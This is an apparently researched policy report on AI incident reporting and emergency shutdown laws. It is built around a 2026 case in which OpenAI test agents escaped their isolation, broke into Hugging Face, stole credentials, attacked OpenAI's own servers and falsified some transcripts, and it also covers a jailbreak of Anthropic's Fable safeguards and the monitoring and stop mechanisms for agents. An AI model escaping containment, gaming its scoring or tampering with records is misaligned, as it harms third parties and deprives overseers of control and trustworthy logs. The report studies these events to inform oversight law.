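OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to recognise that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool detected agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure in a separate incident. While investigating that incident, OpenAI staff found stored Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the earlier attack. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI could have taken much longer to connect them to the Hugging Face break-in.

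### How the first account changed

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had assumed that only one or two agents were involved until Wijk and colleagues published their count in late August.

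Even the two reports published on 26 August do not fully agree. OpenAI still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the scoring software was the main target. They also appear to disagree about tampering. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, though only in small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two groups may be referring to different records, but the disagreement matters because investigators of a future incident will rely on the same kinds of records.

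The outside inquiry had limits. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training were out of scope. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They took no payment, and they state that they disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. When the report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader argued against calling it independent because future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The reader wanted the law to require outside investigations of serious incidents.

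That criticism is right about the terms of access, but within about five weeks the inquiry corrected the public account of scale and motive, which OpenAI's own statements had not done.

### What each rule might have changed

We can't test what another rule would have achieved in July 2026, so any answer is a judgement. But the record shows several earlier failures with the same cause. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for getting answers by probing their surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. On 5 July its staff closed the specific flaw the agents had used, but within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way out.

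A duty to test the agents' isolation once, before the first run, would probably not have worked, because the agents used flaws nobody knew about. A duty to test it again after a breach, using agents as capable as the ones that had escaped, would have had a much better chance of working, and would have given staff a reason to examine closely the server that had just failed. The FRONTIER Act does not clearly require either test, because its list of what a framework must cover does not mention isolating models under test. The Under Secretary could add this to the minimum requirements.

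OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate itself, after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The June alert reached the right people, who investigated and let the test continue. OpenAI's new policy is stronger because staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A law could require the same, which might have stopped the June test.

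OpenAI already had better safeguards for its public products. It found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. A law that covered only released models would not have applied to the dangerous activity, which took place before release with those protections off.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the 72 hours had started on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. If they had started on 20 July, it would have been due two days after OpenAI told the public. On 5 July, OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that agents had damaged a server during a test and that nobody had lost control of a model. Even with a report, a new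 federal office might not have acted within three days. The requirement would more likely have helped inside OpenAI, where the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet appreciate the significance of the message board. Someone preparing the report might have asked about it.

An emergency order would probably have made little difference. No official could have named the right developer before 20 July, and the damage that OpenAI knew about on 5 July fell far short of an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI stopped the test soon after the alert on 19 July, and it halted all training and use of the main research model on 25 July. An order would have mattered if OpenAI had refused to stop. It could also have mattered if the agents had still been attacking someone when OpenAI identified them, although OpenAI would have had the same reasons to stop them itself.

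In this case, routine duties were more likely to have helped than emergency powers, especially a duty that set conditions for restarting a test after a breach. This is only weak evidence against emergency powers, because they are mainly useful against developers who won't cooperate, and OpenAI cooperated.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

A single incident may be unusual, even if it is well documented. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined about 1,400 incidents of AI harm to see whether anyone had halted the system. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 of the incidents and found no halt in roughly 80% of them.

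The exclusions do not change the result much. The share of the original 1,400 cases without a stop would still be about 69% if somebody had stopped the system in every excluded case, and about 83% if nobody had.

Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, Perez asked what was missing:

| Type of harm or system | What was mostly missing |
|---|---|
| Informational, economic and societal harm | Legal authority or an institution able to use it |
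| Physical harm | Technical means |
| Agentic systems, which act through tools with little supervision | Technical means |

If this is right, an emergency power on its own would do the least good against the systems that most worry its supporters, because an official could order a company to halt a group of agents that the company had no reliable way to halt. Perez therefore proposes both emergency authority and a duty to maintain the ability to stop systems. He surveyed 40 laws and other governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping systems.

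The 80% figure has three limitations. If someone stops a system early, it may never cause enough harm to enter a collection of harmful incidents, so the collection probably understates how often people intervene successfully. Two language models can also make the same mistake, particularly when they have to estimate the effect of a stop that did not happen. Finally, the total combines very different events. Halting a model may do little about a false image that has already spread, while halting an agent in the middle of an attack could prevent most of the damage.

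The Hugging Face case does not fit neatly into either of Perez's categories. On 27 June, OpenAI had full authority over its own test and could presumably have ended it, although it has since started building tools to halt tests faster and more reliably. The staff on call did not think what they saw was serious enough to end the test. Perez's broader theory covers this case because it separates the evidence that justifies a stop from the authority and technical means to carry one out. A legislature could give people the authority and means to stop a system, and they might still not stop it if nobody has defined what should trigger that decision.

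### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta called it "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleged, the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). His two claims are based on general law. One alleges misleading statements about safety and other breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The other alleges a public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

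OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesman pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

OpenAI's own timeline gives Bonta a good argument on foreseeability. The company may have been unable to foresee the second flaw, but it had found a serious breach on 5 July and restarted testing two days later. It concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Whether this amounts to a public nuisance is a harder question that can't be settled from the timeline alone.

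The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant, so the court-ordered changes would probably matter much more. Such suits can deter carelessness and compensate for it, but they are too slow to serve as a warning system. This one came four months after the attack.

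### What developers must report

The FRONTIER Act would give the government reports much sooner than the laws already in force in California and Europe do, and it also defines an incident differently.

| | What must a developer report? | To whom? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; the police or another law enforcement agency if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement |
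| California's SB 53 | A similar list, but loss of control and breaches involving model weights count only if they cause death or injury | State Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or another suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the voluntary code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

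The AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about halting a model, and Lieu's separate bill would deal with disclosure.

The difference in definitions matters more for near misses than the difference in deadlines. Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face attack, so it would probably not count as a loss of control under SB 53. It might still qualify as deception, but only if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The U.S. House bill drops the injury requirement for loss of control, which makes it much better suited to collecting near misses, but it does not define "loss of control". One developer might report every agent that left its test environment and another only those it could not switch off, in which case comparing their totals would not show which company was safer.

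The bill would also make large developers send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Members of the public could report incidents too. This could have helped in July, when the victim knew about the attack a week before the developer did. If OpenAI had reported its server breach by 8 July and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the following week, an official with both reports could at least have asked OpenAI whether the two incidents were connected. The bill's reporting section does not require a developer to warn a company attacked by its model, although the victim usually needs the information most urgently.

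From 2028 the Under Secretary would give Congress a yearly summary of the incidents, with names removed. That would let lawmakers see whether incidents were becoming more common. Engineers at other companies would need more detail to avoid the same failures, but the section does not provide for sharing it with them.

### Why a company might hide an incident

A reporting duty can make companies less open if a report exposes them to punishment. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports, and those who did could sue developers for breaching the same section of the bill. That section also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an honest report might show that a developer had broken its framework, which could cost it up to $1 million a day. The section does not protect developers that report their own failures.

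Suppose a company that hides an incident for a year has a 10% chance of getting caught and would then pay the maximum penalty of $365 million. Its expected penalty is $36.5 million, so it would save money by staying silent if it expected an honest report to cost more than that in lawsuits and lost business. Raising the penalty for hiding an incident makes reporting more attractive, but raising the penalty for the original failure has the opposite effect.

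Most concealment would probably be less deliberate. The 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer learns certain facts, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report. Staff can also describe a breach as an ordinary server failure, and may believe this. A reporting duty therefore works badly without a monitoring duty, and a regulator should be suspicious of a large developer that never reports anything.

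The California case may already have affected these calculations. Bonta supports his claims with OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control. He also accuses the company of withholding information. The complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public and redacted material, according to a passage that The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* takes from CyberScoop. Other developers could decide to be more open with investigators, or to count fewer incidents. Wijk and colleagues write that a similar concern, that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, influenced how they drafted and edited their report, though they stand by its conclusions.

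Congress could reduce the incentive to hide incidents by barring regulators from using a prompt and complete report as evidence for a fine, while keeping heavy penalties for concealment. Regulators could still punish the underlying failure if they proved it from other records, and victims could still sue. Some careless developers would escape a fine this way. That seems acceptable for near misses, where little harm has occurred and the information is worth more than the penalty, but much less so after a real catastrophe. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, without letting careless developers escape fines. If it raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty for a year of silence would rise from $36.5 million to $182.5 million.

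## How an emergency order would work

Officials also need legal authority to act on an alarming incident report. Few of the instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping systems, so lawmakers have little to copy. The most detailed proposal before the U.S. House of Representatives is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which sets out the Secretary of Commerce's power to order a halt. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The text of Trahan's rewrite was still not public in late November, so the July version of section 8 is the latest public version.

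### The trigger

The Secretary could act after finding that a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. The risk must therefore be imminent, but the disaster could be years away. Read literally, the trigger covers any model that could already help someone build a biological weapon, even if nobody is trying to. A court might demand more urgency, because otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing. Congress could settle this by requiring evidence that the harm might begin before slower measures could prevent it.

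The power covers development and internal use as well as public release, so the Secretary could halt a training run or restrict a model that no customer has ever used. It does not cover a dangerous model from a company that has never trained a model above the computing threshold.

For the very largest developers, the warning could come in an IVO's referral to the Secretary, due within 72 hours. The IVO has to refer a model only if it also fails the IVO's usual test of benefits against risk. An IVO would therefore not have to refer a model it considered dangerous but extremely useful, although the Secretary could still issue an order against it.

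An IVO would also have a legal reason not to make a referral. Its immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes does not clearly cover a developer's claim for revenue lost because of a mistaken referral. The duty to refer would give the IVO a defence, but extending the immunity to good-faith referrals would be safer.

### From finding to order

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger left no time for that, the Secretary could skip both steps and explain why in writing.

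A final order needs a full written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who published none would avoid the assessment. A deadline for publishing them would prevent this.

The Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would make the decision. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office would presumably have most of the technical knowledge, but could ignore the advice.

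The order could be narrow. For instance, it could let a developer keep a model running without internet access, or block one category of customer, or allow use only with specified safeguards. It would have to describe the dangerous practice, set a timetable and state the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making small changes and releasing the model under a new name.

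Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Someone who did so wilfully could also face a $1 million fine and ten years in prison.

### Hearings, courts and expiry

A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. If the Secretary issues it that day and everyone then uses the full time allowed, the process runs like this:

| Day | What happens |
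|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to decide the case after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires unless the Secretary renews it |

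A developer that applied on the first day would get a decision by day 31, and the provisional order would then expire within a week. If the Secretary failed to decide before day 45, the order would lapse, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. This would protect developers from a department that stalls, but a missed deadline could also end the order on a dangerous model.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to support the order with "adequate evidence," a term the bill does not define. A hearing officer could run the proceedings, but the Secretary would decide the outcome, and so would judge whether the government had met its burden of proof.

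Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire after 45 days, a judge might never consider whether it was lawful, even though 45 days is long enough to ruin a product launch. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Under that standard, judges ask whether the Secretary reasoned sensibly from the evidence, rather than deciding for themselves whether the model is dangerous. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

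The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but would need a new finding based on current facts for each renewal.

### Restarting the model

The Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer met its conditions or the imminent risk had passed. A developer could apply to have an order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary could also lift an order in part, so a model could return in stages, perhaps first for internal tests and then for a few customers.

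If an order simply expired, however, the developer could restart everything at once without testing anything. OpenAI's hasty restart in July shows how badly that can go. Another part of the bill lets the Under Secretary require an extra IVO assessment of a very large developer after a critical safety incident. Section 8 would be stronger if it normally required such an assessment before a restart.

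### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower, because DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. There are four kinds:

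- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The fourth has no minimum level of harm. A customer service agent that started seeking good reviews instead of solving problems might qualify, although DHS's response would have to be proportionate. But DHS could not act against a model that had shown in tests that it could design a pathogen but had not yet misbehaved.

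Incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the bill would cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. Anadolu Agency suggests that it probably would not. This is arguable, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent inside another company's systems has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing." It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the research model that did most of the damage was not on sale. It would be odd for a bill that followed the attack so closely to leave this unclear.

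The revenue test could also exempt new models. A company is covered if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, a new model would have earned nothing in the year before it came out. DHS would revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and could fix this.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no procedure for restarting a model. Section 8 is much better on both points.

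But unlike section 8, it would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop their systems and, once an order was issued, to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which investigators would need. Under section 8, an official could order a stop that the developer had no means to carry out.

### Three other approaches

In September 2026, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The bill would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The senators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Their talks had stalled by the end of the month,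 according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft in Congress. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that under this draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The EU AI Act is the only one of these measures in force. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission can also talk to the provider first and accept binding commitments instead. This power mainly controls access to the European market. A model withdrawn from Europe could keep running in an American data centre, so the power would do little against an agent attacking someone from there.

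| | Trigger | Who decides | When courts get involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (in a House committee) | Imminent catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Secretary of Commerce | After a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in a House committee) | A covered incident that has already occurred outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | After an order |
| Senate draft (talks stalled in September; no published text) | A model judged unsafe for release | The federal government; details unsettled | After a decision to block |
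| Anthropic draft (circulated privately, then leaked) | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Before a model is blocked |
| EU AI Act (in force) | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | European Commission | After a decision |

Going to court first can be quick, because American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. The standard of evidence matters more than speed, because an official who suspects a rare danger will usually be wrong.

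### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one release in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm, such as a set of tests or an IVO's review, flags 90% of dangerous releases and 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 releases, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 1.8% of the flagged releases (90 of 5,085) would be dangerous.

In general, if π is the share of releases that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the alarm catches and *f* the share of safe releases it flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

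*q* = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

With 50 releases a year, officials would see two or three false alarms a year and a real one about every 22 years.

It can still make sense to stop a model on such weak evidence. Let *D* be the cost of stopping it and *L* the loss that stopping would avert if the danger were real. Stopping saves *qL* on average and costs *D*, so it is worthwhile when

*q* > *D*/*L*

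If an alarm concerns a possible $100 billion disaster and stopping the model would cost $500 million in lost business and disruption, *D*/*L* is 0.5%, which is below 1.8%. Stopping the model would avoid about $1.8 billion in losses on average, more than the $500 million it would cost, so the Secretary should order the stop even though the model is almost certainly safe.

If the disaster would instead cost $10 billion and everything else stays the same, *D*/*L* is 5% and the stop saves only about $180 million on average, so the Secretary should look for better evidence or a cheaper measure. For a disaster that only just reached the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion property threshold, the same alarm would justify a stop costing at most about $18 million.

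These results depend on which models officials consider. If they act only on models that have already broken out of a test, perhaps one in 20 is dangerous, and the same alarm would be correct about 49% of the time. The AI Kill Switch Act requires that an incident has occurred, so it should produce fewer false alarms than section 8, but officials would act later.

Alarms could also become less accurate. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If the alarm in the example caught only half of the dangerous releases and still flagged 5% of the safe ones, 1% of its alarms would be for dangerous releases.

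The formula also matters for the Anthropic draft. If a judge required proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the government would lose the $100 billion case, even though a 1.8% chance is enough under the formula. A judge could instead require proof that a serious *risk* more likely than not existed, which is much easier to show. Any law that requires going to court first should specify which the government has to prove.

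### What stopping a model means

Many copies of a commercial model usually run on servers in several data centres. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, and each copy uses the same weights to produce a reply. The developer can therefore intervene at several points.

Cutting off access is the simplest measure. The developer can suspend one account, a group of users or everybody. This works well against a person using the model to plan an attack, but it may have no effect on the developer's own agents, which don't need a customer account.

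Reducing computing power slows a model down or limits how many copies run at once. It can give staff time to investigate a large group of agents, but a slow agent can still do damage.

Disabling a capability might mean removing the model's internet connection or its ability to run code, while the rest of the service keeps working. But a capable agent may find another way to get the same result, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet a second time.

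Reverting to an older version keeps the service running for customers while engineers examine the new one. This works only if the developer has kept the older version in working order and that version does not have the same flaw.

A full shutdown stops inference, the process by which a model produces its outputs. The model can then do nothing more, but programs an agent has already planted on other computers may keep running, and passwords it has stolen still work until someone changes them. The weights also still exist, so the developer can restart the model from them and a thief can copy them.

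Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off access and shut the system down. DHS would only have to consider requiring the ability to reduce computing power, disable capabilities or switch to a backup or older version. Officials would probably use these milder measures most, so leaving them optional seems a mistake.

An emergency order can't contain a model once its developer has published the weights. Anyone can download them, run them on rented computers and remove the safeguards. An order could make the developer stop distributing the weights and close its service, but it could not recall copies other people already had. Section 8 binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, which leaves out most unrelated people who downloaded the weights earlier. The last good opportunity to stop an open model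 is therefore before release, when there is usually the least evidence about its risks.

The power to stop a model is also harder to use when services depend on it. A hospital or a bank may have built the model into software that staff use all day, and a sudden stop would interrupt their work. Defenders against cyberattacks would also lose the model, much as Hugging Face had to manage largely without the leading commercial models in July.

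The cost of a stop, *D*, rises as more services come to rely on a model. In the $100 billion case, if *D* grew from $500 million to $2 billion, *D*/*L* would be 2% and the same alarm would no longer justify stopping. A routine duty to keep a tested fallback would hold that cost down and make an emergency order easier to use. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address this problem by requiring DHS to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and companies to warn affected users where practicable.

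### Would an order arrive in time?

An IVO would have three days to make a referral, about as long as agents took to break into Hugging Face. An official who then needed a day to read it would have missed the attack. For fast incidents, the company running the model has to stop it, ideally under something like OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts.

Officials may also not know whom to order, as the July attack showed. The Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track agents and verify who built them, according to WLRN. Until such methods exist, how quickly officials can issue an order matters less than how long they take to identify the developer.

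An emergency order would be more useful against slower dangers, where the government would probably have days or weeks to act. For example, a developer might refuse to withdraw a model that gives useful help with weapons, or might restart a system before fixing it. A government might also want to stop a planned release.

### Is the switch itself a danger?

A mechanism that can turn off a widely used model would attract attackers. Someone who gained control of it could shut down thousands of businesses at once, or threaten to do so for ransom. This would be a very strong objection to the AI Kill Switch Act if the act gave the government one switch for every model, but Anadolu Agency points out that it would not. Companies would carry out the orders, and DHS would have no direct access to their servers.

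Any company that runs a model can already turn it off somehow, so a legal duty would mostly make an existing control more reliable. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would make shutdowns harder to abuse but also slower. The model should also have no access to the controls. Agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure in July, and a shutdown switch on the same network might have been one of their targets.

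A shutdown procedure that nobody has tested may fail when it is needed. The AI Kill Switch Act would have DHS check that a company had carried out an order, but it does not explicitly require practice shutdowns. DHS could require them in its rules, perhaps starting with shutdowns of a small part of a service.

### Abuse and hesitation

Winter and Bullock fear that officials could use the power to punish a company they disliked, and the 45 days without ordinary court review give some reason for that fear. A Secretary might win a concession just by privately threatening an order. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary restrict a model for some categories of people and not others, and it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the government could conceivably keep using a model it had taken away from everyone else.

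The bill has some protections against misuse. The Secretary must give reasons, Congress gets a copy of every order, and section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could avoid that last rule by citing some other reason, and an administration can act without such a statute, as in the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. The Secretary also need not publish provisional orders, so the public would see only final ones. Letting a judge review a provisional order within a week, and publishing it once the danger had passed, would remove much of the temptation to misuse these orders.

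Hesitation may be the more common failure. Halting a safe model causes the company losses that are visible the next day, while doing nothing usually leads to no disaster, because most alarms are false. After a few mistaken stops, even a conscientious Secretary may start ignoring warnings. A Secretary who serves a president opposed to AI regulation may never issue an order at all, since Section 8 says only that the Secretary "may" act. The rule that protects companies from other officials makes this worse, because nobody else in the federal government could step in on the same grounds.

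Section 8 does not require the Secretary to answer an IVO's referral. State attorneys general could opt in to receive referrals, so some of them might notice if the Secretary did not act. But the Secretary's reports to Congress would cover orders and would not have to mention referrals that did not lead to one. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within two or three days, with a copy to Congress, would make the decision harder to avoid while leaving it with the Secretary.

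### Graded warnings

Officials might hesitate less if they had options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. In the earlier example, a 1.8% chance of a $10 billion disaster did not justify a $500 million shutdown. Suppose that removing the model's internet access would cost $50 million and avert half of the loss. That would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 1%, so the Secretary should order it after the first alarm and start a second, independent check.

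If the second check is as accurate as the first and also finds danger, the probability that the model is dangerous rises to about 24%. Moving from the restriction to a full stop would cost another $450 million and avert the remaining $5 billion in harm, which is worthwhile if that probability is above 9%. The Secretary should therefore now shut the model down. This conclusion assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, because if both rely on the same flawed test, the second adds almost no evidence.

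Section 8 permits partial restrictions but gives no guidance on when to use them. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to providing it by listing steps that DHS could match to the severity and immediacy of the danger. Neither bill defines warning levels, so a developer could not tell in advance which finding would lead to which measure.

China's emergency law sorts public warnings about natural disasters, accidents and epidemics into four levels, from blue to red. A national emergency plan issued in February 2025 includes AI safety risks among those that authorities should prepare for. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of its risks and respond to emergencies. These measures do not yet establish what evidence about a model would justify a red warning, or who would then switch the model off.

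A government could do much of this planning without any new power to halt models. It could agree on warning levels with developers, keep a list of people who can stop each model at any hour, and rehearse a shutdown with the hospitals and banks that would have to manage without the model. A rehearsal would also give officials a better estimate of *D*, which they would otherwise have to guess during an emergency.

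## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, almost six weeks before members of the House introduced their halting bills, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their developer, Anthropic, couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it had to withdraw both models from everyone.

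### From release to return

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the background to April, when Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos to 12 American companies. The model could find unknown flaws in software and chain them into attacks, so Anthropic considered it too dangerous for the public but useful to companies repairing their own systems. The list of users grew with the government's approval, and Anthropic then added about 50 organisations, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

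Anthropic released both models, Fable and Mythos, on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had safeguards that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

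Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, a source at Anthropic told Axios. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Two days later more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, as PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), but Fable stayed offline. He lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide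 on 1 July.

### A confidential licence requirement

Commerce normally controls exports through published rules. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, privately notifying it that certain transactions now require a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to restrict dealings with particular customers.

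Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person anywhere, including in the United States, except lawful permanent residents. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the requirement applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the requirement had no end date, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary.

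Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the order also covered people with no apparent connection to those services, such as a Canadian accountant.

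### Is a model's reply an export?

When a customer uses Fable, they send and receive text, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology, which the deemed-export rule requires. Commerce explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

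Commerce had also issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use within Commerce's powers, which suggests its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

The other side has a serious argument. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model's reply tells a customer how to build a cyberweapon, the customer has received information that could be controlled technology. Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's replies, as Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing. A rival that can copy much of a model's ability this way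 may not need the weights.

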